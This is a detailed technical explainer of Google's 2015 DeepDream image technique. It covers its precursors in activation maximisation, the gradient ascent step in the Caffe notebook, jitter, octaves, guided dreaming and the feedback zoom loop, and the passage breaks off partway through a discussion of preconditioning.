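# DeepDream: how Google's 2015 technique for amplifying what a neural network sees works

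## What Google published in 2015 and what it built on

DeepDream is a program that alters a photograph so that a trained image-recognition network responds to it more strongly. The user supplies the photo and picks one layer of the network. The program finds the patterns that layer already responds to in the photo, even faintly, changes the pixels slightly to strengthen the response, and repeats this a few dozen times. A cloud with a slightly bird-like outline becomes a bird. A whole sky can fill with animal heads and eyes, or a hillside can break up into pagodas, with the original composition still visible.

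Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka, software engineers at Google, and Christopher Olah, an intern there, made the technique public in June 2015 in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They presented the pictures as a way to inspect what each layer of a classifier had learned. Most of the method was older than their post. To see which part was theirs, readers need to know a little about the network the three used and how a program can apply the network's training procedure to the image.

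### Layers, channels and GoogLeNet

An image classifier takes in the numbers that make up a picture and outputs a score for each category it covers. The classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each compute their output from the output of the layer below. A convolutional layer has a set of small filters, each a block of numbers called weights. The layer slides each filter across its input. At every position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, and in most modern networks it then replaces any negative total with zero. The result at each position is called an activation. All the activations from one filter form a grid called a channel, which maps where one particular pattern occurs in the picture. A layer with several hundred filters outputs several hundred channels.

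Filters in the lowest layer work on raw pixels and can respond to little more than edges and colours. Filters higher up work on the maps produced by the layer below, so they can respond to combinations of patterns, and they cover more of the picture. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) analyses an older, shallower classifier in which a unit in the first convolutional layer covers a patch 11 pixels across and a unit in the fifth covers a patch 163 pixels across.

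Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights in the filters, which start out more or less random. The usual training set in 2015 was the competition subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The subset had about 1.2 million pictures, each with one of 1,000 labels. The training software runs a batch of photos through the network, measures how far the network's scores are from the correct labels, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and goes on to the next batch.

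DeepDream's code uses the GoogLeNet network, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going deeper with convolutions*. An ensemble of seven such networks won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest, missing the right label in its top five guesses on only 6.67% of the test images. GoogLeNet has 22 layers, counting only those with weights. Its designers codenamed the architecture Inception, partly after the internet meme "we need to go deeper", and the title of the 2015 post comes from that codename.

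The bulk of GoogLeNet consists of nine building blocks called Inception modules. Each module runs filters of three sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) side by side on the same input, along with a pooling branch that keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and stacks all the resulting channels together. The modules' names run from 3a to 5b. The number goes up wherever a pooling layer between modules halves the width and height of the grid, and the letter gives the order within a stage. For an input of 224×224 pixels, Szegedy and colleagues list these output sizes:

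| Module | Grid | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| 4a, 4b, 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| 4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| 4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| 5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

Two of these, 3b and 4c, matter most for DeepDream. The output of 3b has 480 channels, each a 28×28 map: 128 from the 1×1 filters, 192 from the 3×3, 96 from the 5×5 and 64 from the pooling branch. The output of 4c has 512 channels on a coarser 14×14 grid, or about 100,000 activations. The published code amplifies this layer unless the user names another. A larger photo gives larger grids with the same number of channels. After 5b, GoogLeNet averages each channel over its grid and turns the averages into 1,000 category scores, but DeepDream normally stops well before this step.

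### Changing the image instead of the weights

Training depends on an algorithm called backpropagation, which finds out how much a small change in each weight would change the error. It starts at the top of the network and works down one layer at a time with the chain rule of calculus. Suppose a layer turns an input $a$ into an output $b$ using weights $w$, and $h$ is the quantity of interest at the top. Once the algorithm has $\partial h/\partial b$, it computes two things:

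$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial b}\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial w}, \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial b}\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial a}.$$

Training uses $\partial h/\partial w$ to correct the weights. The algorithm passes $\partial h/\partial a$ to the layer below, which produced $a$, and repeats the calculation there. In the lowest layer, $a$ is the picture itself, so one more multiplication gives the derivative of $h$ with respect to every pixel value. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 of these derivatives, and each measures how much $h$ would rise if that value increased slightly.

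Training doesn't use these pixel derivatives, because the photos are data and must stay as they are. Caffe, the neural-network software behind DeepDream, can skip them to save work, so the published notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, has to turn on a setting called "force_backward" before it loads the network. Once a program has the pixel derivatives, it can keep all the weights fixed and change the picture instead. The quantity $h$ can also be the score for a category or a single activation deep inside the network, rather than an error.

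### Work before 2015

Researchers had used this idea for decades. Mahendran and Vedaldi trace the inversion of neural networks by backpropagation to a 1986 paper by R. J. Williams. For deep networks the usual starting point is Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who wanted to know what a unit in the second or third layer computes. They held the weights $\theta$ fixed and searched for the input $x$ that makes the activation of one unit as large as possible:

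$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(\theta, x).$$

They named the method activation maximization. The condition $\|x\|=\rho$ fixes the overall magnitude of the input. Without it, the search could keep raising the activation by increasing the contrast. Each run started from random pixels, moved them along the gradient, rescaled the result to the average magnitude of the training images, and stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. The networks were small by later standards, and the Montreal group had trained them on 28×28 images of handwritten digits and 12×12 patches of natural scenes. They tried nine random starting images per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern.

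Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to a classifier trained on ImageNet. Their target was a category. Writing $S_c(I)$ for the score that the network gives image $I$ in category $c$, they looked for

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda\|I\|_2^2,$$

where the second term penalises extreme pixel values. They started from a blank image and at the end added back the average of the training photos. They also chose the raw score over the probability that the network derives from it, since a search can raise a probability by pushing the other categories down, which does nothing for the picture. The results were recognisable, if odd: one image would combine several aspects of an object's appearance.

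A year later Mahendran and Vedaldi, also at Oxford, asked a different question: how much of a photo survives in a given layer? They recorded the layer's activations $\Phi_0$ for the photo, started again from random noise, and changed the noise until its activations $\Phi(x)$ matched:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x).$$

The term $\mathcal{R}$ favours images that resemble natural ones. The images recovered from every convolutional layer were photographically faithful to the original, though they grew fuzzier with depth. Those recovered from the layers above had similar parts in a different arrangement, sometimes with several copies of the same object.

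Popular accounts have confused this history. In *DeepDream*, an article drawn from a book on art and machines, Arthur I. Miller says the Oxford researchers adjusted the connections between neurons, and he credits Mordvintsev with the idea of keeping the connections fixed and changing the image instead. The papers contradict both claims. This whole line of work kept the weights fixed. Erhan and colleagues did so in 2009, Simonyan and colleagues state that they leave the weights as training set them and optimise only the image, and Mahendran and Vedaldi also minimise over the image alone.

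### The banana, and what was new

The June 2015 post begins its account of the technique with this older kind of synthesis. To find out what sort of image a network would classify as a banana, Mordvintsev and colleagues start from random noise and adjust it little by little to raise its banana score. They report that this "doesn't work very well" by itself, but does work if they also require the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels.

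That constraint is needed because the classifier was trained only on photographs. Nothing in training specified what its scores should be for the countless pixel patterns that no camera would produce. Many of those patterns also score highly, and a search based only on the score does nothing to avoid them. Mahendran and Vedaldi encountered the same problem. When they made their natural-image term very weak, the activations of the resulting images still closely matched the target, but the images hardly resembled natural pictures.

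The form of the constraint also matters. The penalty in the 2013 class images limits extreme pixel values but ignores differences between adjacent pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi added a term that penalises those differences, which suppresses fine speckle but washes out edges. In the same month as the Google post, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several more constraints of this type, because earlier versions of the method had produced less recognisable images.

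After the banana example, the post describes a version with no target category. The user feeds in any photo, picks a layer, and has the program strengthen whatever that layer already responds to. Mordvintsev and colleagues put the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" The code does this by increasing the combined size of all the layer's activations. This creates a feedback loop, because each round of edits strengthens the favoured patterns and gives the next round more to amplify.

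DeepDream is a fairly small step from the earlier papers. Erhan and colleagues had already worked on hidden layers, one unit at a time and starting from noise, and Mahendran and Vedaldi had used a whole layer with a fixed target to match. DeepDream also uses a whole layer, but it has no target and starts from a photo. What appears depends on the photo and the layer, so nobody has to choose it in advance. Starting from a photo probably also partly replaces the constraint used for the banana image, since a photo already has natural statistics.

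### From a night in May to an archived repository

In an interview with Bailey (2019), *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, Mordvintsev recalls waking from a nightmare and, at two in the morning, trying an experiment he had had in mind for some time. He wanted a network to add detail to a real image, as super-resolution software does when it enlarges a photo, and was not trying to make art. The network added detail, though not the kind he expected. Miller dates the night to May 18, 2015, but one of the early pictures that Bailey reproduces is dated May 16, so the evidence only narrows the date to May 2015. Mordvintsev worked on Google's SafeSearch filter in Zurich at the time, and this was a side project. He put some of the results on an internal site, where, by Miller's account, colleagues in California took them up at once.

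Vice's *was this psychedelic image made by man or machine* reported on an image that had leaked on Reddit shortly before Google published its explanation. The image showed a mass of squirrels, slugs, dogs and eyes, and its caption said that a computer had created it on its own. Google's post is now dated June 18, but the broadcaster KQED gave the date as June 17. The user moonmilk started a discussion on the site MetaFilter, *teaching the machine to hallucinate* (2015), at 10:55 p.m. on June 17, so the post was already up by that site's clock. KQED later counted 2,324 comments on it.

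Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released the code on July 1 with a second post, *DeepDream* (2015). The code was a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with runnable code, and it let users choose the image, the layer, the number of iterations and how far to zoom in, or use a different network. They suggested the tag #deepdream for sharing results, and the name of the code soon replaced "Inceptionism" as the name of the technique. Running the notebook took some skill, and the artist Mario Klingemann told Bailey that installing Caffe was "a very painful hurdle". Websites soon let people skip the installation. KQED noted that one site offered a choice between "a nap" and "a night's sleep", which set how long it kept reprocessing the picture. Tyka (2016), in *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, recalled that programmers quickly rewrote the method in many other languages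 and software packages.

Google archived its original *deepdream* repository on December 22, 2023. Anyone can still read and copy the code, but it uses Python 2 and will not run on current versions of Python without changes. *DeepDream*, a tutorial for Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, provides a minimal implementation of the same method.

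## The gradient ascent step and what it maximises

Every change that DeepDream makes to a picture comes from one short function in Google's notebook, `make_step`. Each call alters the picture once, and by default the program makes ten calls at each of the image sizes it works through. The function takes the picture, the name of a layer (module 4c by default) and a step size, and then does the following:

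1. It picks two random whole numbers from −32 to 32 and shifts the picture sideways by one and vertically by the other. Pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge.
2. It runs the shifted picture forward through the network as far as the chosen layer.
3. It fills in the gradient at that layer, meaning the numbers from which backpropagation will start.
4. It runs backpropagation down to the pixels, which yields a derivative for every colour value in the picture.
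5. It divides these derivatives by their average absolute size, multiplies them by 1.5 and adds them to the picture.
6. It undoes the shift.
7. It resets any colour value below 0 to 0 and any value above 255 to 255.

Steps 2 to 5 are the gradient ascent itself. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* lists the random shift and the division by the average among a few "simple tricks" found useful for getting good images.

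### Copying the activations into the gradient

Caffe keeps two arrays of the same shape for each layer. `data` holds the activations, and `diff` holds the derivative of the quantity of interest, $h$, with respect to each activation. During training, Caffe computes the topmost `diff` from the error in the network's scores. DeepDream has no correct label and therefore no error, so the notebook copies `data` into `diff` instead, using `dst.diff[:] = dst.data`.

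That line defines the objective without ever writing it down. It sets the derivative with respect to each activation $a_i$ equal to $a_i$ itself, and the quantity with that derivative is

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|a\|_2^2,$$

half the squared L2 norm of the layer's activations. (The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares.) The notebook describes its objective as the L2 norm. The norm has the gradient $a/\|a\|_2$, which points in the same direction and differs only in length, and step 5 discards the length. Maximising the norm, its square or half its square therefore changes the picture in exactly the same way. When Mordvintsev (2016), in *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, rewrote the program for another software library, he stated the objective openly as the square of the layer's output.

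Backpropagation then gives the derivative for each pixel value $x_j$:

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

The factor $\partial a_i/\partial x_j$ measures how much unit $i$ would respond to a change in pixel value $x_j$. Activation maximization, the 2009 method, follows this derivative for a single unit. DeepDream sums it over all the units in the layer, weighting each by its current activation. A unit with an activation of 5 has ten times the weight of a unit at 0.5, and a unit at zero has none. Zeros occur because Szegedy and colleagues built GoogLeNet so that all its convolutions replace negative totals with zero.

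Maximising this sum turns a cloud into a bird in the June 2015 post. Suppose the edge of a cloud curves a little like a bird's back. Some units in the layer that respond to such curves, or to feathers or heads, will have small positive activations there, while units for wheels or windows stay at zero. The step changes the pixels to increase the activations of the active units, so on the next forward run those units have more weight in the sum.

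DeepDream differs from some closely related methods because it recomputes the weights at every step. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) uses "deep dreaming" for a procedure in which the user names a category, such as "cat", and the program edits a landscape to raise that category's score. The paper points out that the weights in this procedure do not depend on what the network currently predicts. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) describes a method in between, called caricaturization, which records the photo's activations once and uses them as fixed weights for the whole run. Apart from the added natural-image penalties, its first step points in the same direction as DeepDream's. Later steps differ because DeepDream recomputes its weights from the altered picture.

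### A toy case

An example with two pixels and two units, made up for illustration and not taken from the notebook, is enough to show the feedback. The layer is linear, with weights $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, so each unit depends on one pixel and the first unit responds twice as strongly as the second. The starting image is $x = (1, 1)$ and the step size is 0.5.

The activations are $Wx = (2, 1)$. The pixel gradient is $W^\top a = (4, 1)$, in which the first unit's advantage counts twice, once through its activation and once through its sensitivity to the pixel. The mean absolute gradient is 2.5, so the program multiplies the gradient by $0.5/2.5 = 0.2$ and adds $(0.8, 0.2)$ to the image. Two such steps give:

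| | Image | Activations | Ratio of activations | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | (4, 1) |
| After step 1 | (1.8, 1.2) | (3.6, 1.2) | 3 | (7.2, 1.2) |
| After step 2 | (2.66, 1.34) | (5.31, 1.34) | about 4 | (10.63, 1.34) |

Both activations rise, but the stronger one rises faster. The first pixel gets 80% of the change in the first step and 86% in the second. Because the objective squares the activations, the ratio of the stronger to the weaker grows without limit. If the objective were their plain sum, the gradient would be $(2, 1)$ at every step, and the ratio would go from 2 to 2.5 to 2.8 and level off at 4.

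If the pixels start at $(0, 1)$ instead, the first unit's activation is zero, so its weight is zero and its pixel never changes. In a real network, units share pixels, so an edit that favours one pattern can activate a unit that was previously inactive. Even so, DeepDream can amplify a pattern only if some trace of it is already present.

### The size of a step, and clipping

In the toy case the mean absolute gradient rises from 2.5 to 4.2 after a single step. In a real network it also varies between layers, depending on the number of units and the size of their activations. A fixed multiple of the raw gradient might leave the picture almost unchanged for one layer and ruin it for another. Dividing by the mean absolute gradient removes this dependence, so with the default step size each call changes the colour values by 1.5 levels on average, on a scale from 0 to 255, whatever the layer.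 In a comment in the later notebook, Mordvintsev also explains that normalising should let one step size work for different layers and networks.

The figure of 1.5 is an average over the whole picture, so an area with strong responses can take most of the change while a blank patch of sky stays nearly as it was. The normalisation also keeps the process from settling. Ordinary gradient ascent slows down near a maximum because the gradient shrinks, whereas these steps keep the same average size. How far the picture drifts from the photo depends largely on how many steps the user asks for.

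The function ends by clipping the pixel values to keep the image valid. The notebook subtracts the average ImageNet colour (104 for blue, 116 for green and 122 for red) from the picture before the network processes it, so it limits the blue values, for example, to between −104 and 151. Clipping removes the part of any change that would take a value past its limit, so the average of 1.5 levels holds only before clipping.

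Clipping also limits how far the program can raise the objective just by increasing contrast, which Erhan and colleagues prevented by fixing the magnitude of the image. GoogLeNet has two normalisation layers near its input, which rescale the activations and probably weaken the effect of contrast. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that a hard limit by itself tends to leave pixels stuck at the extremes, so they added a gradual penalty. DeepDream has only the hard limit, but its runs are short. If the user switches clipping off, the notebook rescales the colours before displaying the picture.

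### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

Gradient ascent doesn't guarantee a recognisable picture. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows that simply optimising an image to activate a unit fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that the network responds to strongly. Carefully tuning the step size doesn't prevent this. A long run brings out some of what the unit detects in photos, but the fine patterns still dominate.

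They say nobody fully understands why these patterns form, but an important part of the cause seems to be the way networks shrink the picture. GoogLeNet's lowest layer moves its 7×7 filters two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). Along any row, the filter covers every other pixel from four positions and the pixels in between from only three. In two dimensions, some pixels fall under the filter 16 times and others 9 times. Backpropagation adds up one contribution per position, so the pixel derivatives tend to contain a regular grid even where the photo is uniform. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, trace the checkerboards in many machine-made images to this uneven overlap.

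The problem can occur even when the filter covers every pixel equally often. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2×2 filter, weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1, and a stride of 2, applied to a 16×16 image of ones. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the derivative of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every 2×2 block and +1 at the other three. This periodic pattern doesn't depend on the image.

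Max pooling adds less regular noise. It passes on only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so on the way back only that value receives a derivative and its neighbours get zero. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the effect in ResNet50, a later image classifier. The share of fine detail in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling operation and was clearly lower when they used average pooling instead. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, which is good evidence that the noise comes more from the architecture than from what the network learned.

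The noisy derivatives are still correct. The layer's response depends more on some pixels than on their neighbours, so a program that exploits this raises the objective. As in the plain banana search, nothing keeps the result close to natural images. Olah and colleagues connect the patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Odena and colleagues suggest that the uneven derivatives may make adversarial examples worse, though they did not test this.

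The problem persists in newer systems. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied gradient ascent to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. They raised one channel's activation to 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal use, and got a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and fur, so a high activation evidently doesn't make for a coherent picture. Without a prepared starting image, every channel they tried produced fine noise. In DeepDream, the user's photo normally serves as that starting image.

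### How jitter helps

The random shift at the start of each step, or jitter, reduces the noise further. The network's grid of strides and pooling windows is fixed, so the shift moves the photo relative to it. A pixel that falls under 16 filter positions in one step may fall under 9 in the next, so changes that depend on the grid partly cancel over several steps. An eye or a patch of fur produces much the same response wherever it falls on the grid, so changes that strengthen these features add up.

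The jitter can shift the photo by up to 32 pixels in either direction along each axis. Neighbouring positions in module 4c are 16 pixels apart in the input image, and those in 3b are 8 pixels apart, so the largest shift spans two grid spacings for 4c and four for 3b. Shifting by a whole number of spacings doesn't change how the photo lines up with the grid, which leaves $16 \times 16 = 256$ distinct alignments for 4c. The 65 possible shifts along each axis cover all of them almost equally often, but ten steps can sample at most ten, so the cancellation is incomplete.

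Odena and colleagues compared DeepDream images made with and without the shifts. The artifacts were severe when the network stayed in a fixed position and milder when its position changed at each step. They credit Tyka with first pointing out the connection, and they think DeepDream also benefits from amplifying many features at once and working at several image sizes.

Mahendran and Vedaldi, who adopted jitter from the Google post, describe it as a change of objective. The program optimises the average response over all shifts of the image instead of the response to one image, and each step samples one of those shifts. In their tests on a classifier's "tree frog" unit, jitter produced larger and crisper structures.

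*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that jitter, which shifts the image randomly, sharpens the result but doesn't fix unnatural colours or repeated fragments that don't form a coherent whole. DeepDream pictures have many such fragments. In his 2016 notebook, Mordvintsev found that visualisations of single channels still consisted mostly of fine detail, even with jitter and several image sizes. To counter this, he boosted the coarser components of the gradient before each step.

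### Guided dreaming

The copying line is the only part of `make_step` that determines what the program amplifies, so a user can change the result by replacing that line. Google's notebook includes one example of a replacement, which takes the weights from a second picture, the guide image.

The program first runs the guide image forward to the chosen layer and stores its activations. At each position $q$ of the guide's grid this gives a list of numbers $y_q$, one per channel. During each step the program has a similar list $a_p$ for every position $p$ in the picture it is altering. It computes the dot product of every $a_p$ with every $y_q$, finds the guide position $q^*(p)$ with the largest product for each $p$, and writes that position's activations into the gradient:

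$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial a_p} = y_{q^*(p)}, \qquad\text{which corresponds to}\qquad h = \sum_p \max_q \; a_p \cdot y_q.$$

This takes about seven million dot products per step at full size, because at 3b the notebook's 1,024×575-pixel sky photo has roughly 9,200 grid positions and a 224×224 guide has 784.

A guide can reverse the outcome in the toy case. Suppose the two activations $(2, 1)$ are two channels at one position, and the guide has two positions, with activations $(0, 3)$ and $(1, 0)$. The dot products are 3 and 2, so the program picks $(0, 3)$ and changes only the second pixel. After one step of the same size the activations are $(2, 2)$, and after another they are $(2, 3)$, so the channel that dominated before now has the smaller activation.

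The matching ignores layout, so a petal in a corner of the guide can be the best match for any position in the photo. It also favours guide positions with large activations, because the notebook doesn't divide the dot products by the magnitudes of the activation lists. A unit at exactly zero passes no derivative back through the operation that set it to zero, so the guide mainly changes the balance among units that already respond to the photo.

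In the notebook's example, the guide is a picture of flowers, the layer is the whole output of 3b, and the starting image is the sky photo. The notebook concludes only that a guide can change the style of the images without a different training set. It also recommends shrinking large guides, because GoogLeNet was trained on 224×224-pixel images and may miss features that appear much bigger.

Google added guided dreaming after the first release on July 1, 2015. An early copy of the notebook has the copying line inside `make_step` and no guide image. PyImageSearch's *Generating art with guided deep dreaming* (2015), a programming tutorial dated Monday, July 13, says Google released the update "last Friday", which would be July 10. Bumgardner (2015), in *jbum's DeepDream scripts*, published a program on July 12 that already contains the guide function. Google therefore added guided dreaming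 by July 12, most likely on July 10.

Early users described the visible effects of guide images but did not measure them. PyImageSearch used Van Gogh's *Starry Night* to guide a picture of clouds and produced something like the painting's brush strokes. The blog post *Guided Deep Dreams* (2015) tested cogwheels, a cat, a clock face, an owl, a lighthouse and a rubber duck as guides for another cloud photo, and found that a carefully chosen guide could suppress the dogs that otherwise tended to appear.

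## Running the step at several image sizes, and feeding the result back

If the program called `make_step` only on the full-size photo, most of the patterns would come out at about the same scale. A unit responds only to a square window of the image, its receptive field, and the layers below it fix the width of that window in pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width for a stack of $L$ layers as

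$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i,$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. For GoogLeNet, counting the widest filter in each module, the sum up to module 3a is $1 + 6 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 32 = 59$ pixels. Up to 4c it is 299. These are upper limits, because pixels near the centre of the window count for more than those at its edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the effective window takes up only a fraction of the full one.

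The window stays the same size in pixels when the photo is resized. A 299-pixel window spans 29% of the width of a 1,024-pixel photo, but 80% when the photo is shrunk to 373 pixels. The same filters therefore pick up features at a different scale, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2014) point out in *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition*. The TensorFlow tutorial first runs DeepDream at a single size and lists three faults in the result: noise, low resolution, and patterns that all seem to have the same granularity. To address these, it runs the same steps at several sizes, called octaves, as the 2015 notebook does.

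### From the smallest size to the largest

In *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a function named `deepdream` handles the octaves. By default it works as follows:

1. It shrinks the photo by a factor of 1.4 three times and keeps all four versions.
2. It takes the smallest version and calls `make_step` ten times.
3. It subtracts the shrunken photo from the result. The difference, which the code calls `detail`, contains everything the ten steps changed.
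4. It enlarges the detail to the next size and adds it to the photo at that size.
5. It takes ten more steps, subtracts again, and continues in this way up to full size.

Write $B_k$ for the photo at the $k$-th size, $D_k$ for the detail, $U$ for enlargement and $G$ for ten gradient ascent steps. Then

$$D_k = G\big(B_k + U(D_{k-1})\big) - B_k, \qquad D_0 = 0,$$

and the finished picture is $B_4 + D_4$. The notebook's sky photo goes through these sizes:

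| Octave | Image size | 4c window, in pixels of the full-size photo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 373 × 210 | 820 |
| 2 | 522 × 294 | 586 |
| 3 | 731 × 411 | 419 |
| 4 | 1,024 × 575 | 299 |

That makes 40 steps in all. They take about as much computation as 19 steps at full size, because each octave has roughly half as many pixels as the next larger one.

A pattern 40 pixels wide at the smallest image size ends up about 110 pixels wide. By then, the program has run 30 more steps on the image. The network processes the enlarged pattern like any other part of the picture, so the later steps can draw finer patterns inside it, such as small eyes in the fur of a head from the first octave.

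The subtraction in step 3 keeps the photo sharp. The smallest version of the sky has only 13% of the original's pixels, and enlarging it would blur it. So the program enlarges only the network's changes and takes the photo from the stored version at each size. Enlarging blurs the changes, but the next ten steps can sharpen them.

Mordvintsev's 2016 rewrite, *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, seems to do the opposite. It enlarges the whole altered picture and then adds back the fine detail that the photo lost in shrinking. If $X_k = B_k + D_k$ is the altered picture, that gives

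$$U(X_k) + \big(B_{k+1} - U(B_k)\big) = B_{k+1} + U(D_k),$$

which is what the 2015 code computes. The two are equal because enlarging by linear interpolation treats a sum of images as the sum of the enlarged images.

fchollet (2016), in *Deep Dream*, an example for the Keras software library, also restores the lost detail, but only after the steps at the new size. The network therefore works on a slightly blurred photo in every octave after the first. This version prints its objective, an average over the activations, at every step, so a reader can follow what enlargement does. At 489×326 pixels the value climbs from 0.45 to 5.69 in 20 steps. When the program enlarges the picture to 685×457, it falls to 1.11. It then climbs to 8.30, and the next enlargement brings it down to 1.27. Patterns that suited the units at one size evidently suit them much less when they are 1.4 times as large. Part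 of the fall probably comes from interpolation, which blurs the finest strokes, and the printed values don't separate the two causes.

### Any image size, and very large ones

GoogLeNet's designers built it for 224×224-pixel inputs, but the notebook runs it at four other sizes without changing its weights. Kaiming He and colleagues explain that convolutional layers accept an image of any size, and only fully connected layers need a fixed size, because they have a separate weight for each input number. Szegedy and colleagues place the fixed-size part of GoogLeNet after module 5b, and DeepDream's forward pass stops before it. As the sky photo gets larger, the 4c grid grows from 23×13 positions in the first octave to 64×36 in the last.

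Memory limits the image size, because the program has to store the activations and derivatives of every layer it uses, and these grow with the number of pixels. The 2016 notebook therefore cuts the picture into tiles of 512×512 pixels and computes the gradient for one tile at a time. A unit near the edge of a tile gets no information from the other side, which would leave visible seams if the edges stayed in place. To prevent this, the program shifts the whole picture by a random amount of up to 511 pixels along each axis before every step, so the edges fall somewhere else each time. These shifts also serve as jitter. Any leftover strip no more than half a tile wide gets no update in that step.

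Mordvintsev advises in the notebook that a large photo needs more octaves as well as tiles. With four octaves, a photo 4,096 pixels wide would start at about 1,490 pixels, and even the largest patterns would look small in the finished picture. Eight octaves would reduce the starting width to about 390 pixels, close to the width of the sky photo.

### Dreaming on the output

The notebook then runs `deepdream` 100 times in a loop, starting with the sky photo. Each time, it runs all four octaves, saves the result as a frame, crops 2.5% from each edge, and enlarges the remainder to the original size for the next run. Played in order, the frames look like a continuous zoom into the picture.

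Without the cropping and enlarging, feedback would only repeat or intensify the features of the first image, according to *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes*, a teaching notebook based on Mordvintsev's 2016 code. Small changes between frames give the network something different to work on. The notes also suggest shifting, rotating or distorting the picture.

Each round enlarges the picture by a factor of $1/0.95$, or about 1.053, so a pattern grows by a factor of 1.4, one octave, in six or seven frames. Fine detail from the full-size steps gradually reaches the scale of the patterns that form in the smaller octaves, while the full-size steps keep adding new detail inside it for as long as the loop runs.

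The zoom is also one reason the starting photo soon stops mattering. By frame 29, which the notebook displays as its example, the program has enlarged the picture 29 times, for a magnification of $1.053^{29} \approx 4.4$, and the frame covers an area that was only 231×130 pixels in the sky photo. By the last frame, number 99, the magnification is about 160, and the whole frame corresponds to a patch of roughly 6×4 pixels. Nearly everything in it must have come from the network. The steps are another reason. Each frame takes 40 of them, and each step changes the colours by 1.5 levels on average. If the changes all went in the same direction, they could move the colours by 60 levels out of 255 per frame, enough to paint over most of a photo within a few frames.

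Random noise can therefore replace the photo. Noise contains no clouds or horizon, but by chance it slightly resembles many patterns, and enough repetitions of the loop turn these resemblances into whole scenes. In their June 2015 post, Mordvintsev and colleagues published pictures made this way with a network trained on photos of places, and described them as purely the network's own product. The noise probably still affects which pattern appears where.

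The notebook describes the output of the loop as an endless stream of impressions of things from the training photos, with some patterns appearing more often than others, "suggestive of basins of attraction". In mathematics, a basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which a repeated process ends up in the same place, much as rain falling anywhere in a valley drains into the same river. The toy case with two pixels has one, since the first unit comes to dominate from any start with positive values, however small its pixel is at first. In DeepDream, a basin would mean that many different skies and noise images lead to the same few kinds of pattern. Most of the random starts that Erhan and colleagues tried in 2009 converged in a similar way. Still, the notebook's phrase is an impression from watching the frames, without a count of the patterns, and a loop that keeps zooming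 never settles on one image.

### Equalising coarse and fine changes

Octaves add large patterns, but the gradient at each size still favours fine detail. Mordvintsev therefore boosted the gradient's coarser components in his 2016 pictures of single channels. He had considered rewarding smoothness instead, which amounts to blurring the image a little at every step so that fine detail doesn't overwhelm broad shapes, but he expected that to take more steps.

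His method, Laplacian pyramid gradient normalisation, first blurs the gradient and halves its width and height. It then enlarges this coarse version to the original size and subtracts it from the original, which leaves only the finest detail. The program does this four times, each time starting from the previous coarse version, to get four bands of progressively coarser detail and a small remainder. It divides each of the five by its root-mean-square value, so that fine and coarse detail have the same average strength in the step, and adds them back together at full size. With ten steps in each of three octaves, this produced smooth images in a few seconds on a graphics processor.

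The method is separate from DeepDream, though it is easy to mistake for part of it. The same notebook reproduces DeepDream in a different function, which normalises the gradient as the 2015 code does.

A year later, *Feature Visualization* interpreted the technique as preconditioning, a standard tool in optimisation. Suppose a program describes the picture $x$ by other numbers $z$, with $x = Az$ for some invertible matrix $A$, and does gradient ascent on $z$. If $g$ is the gradient for the pixels, the gradient for $z$ is $A^\top g$, and a step of size $\eta$ changes the picture by

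$$\Delta x = \eta\, A A^\top g.$$

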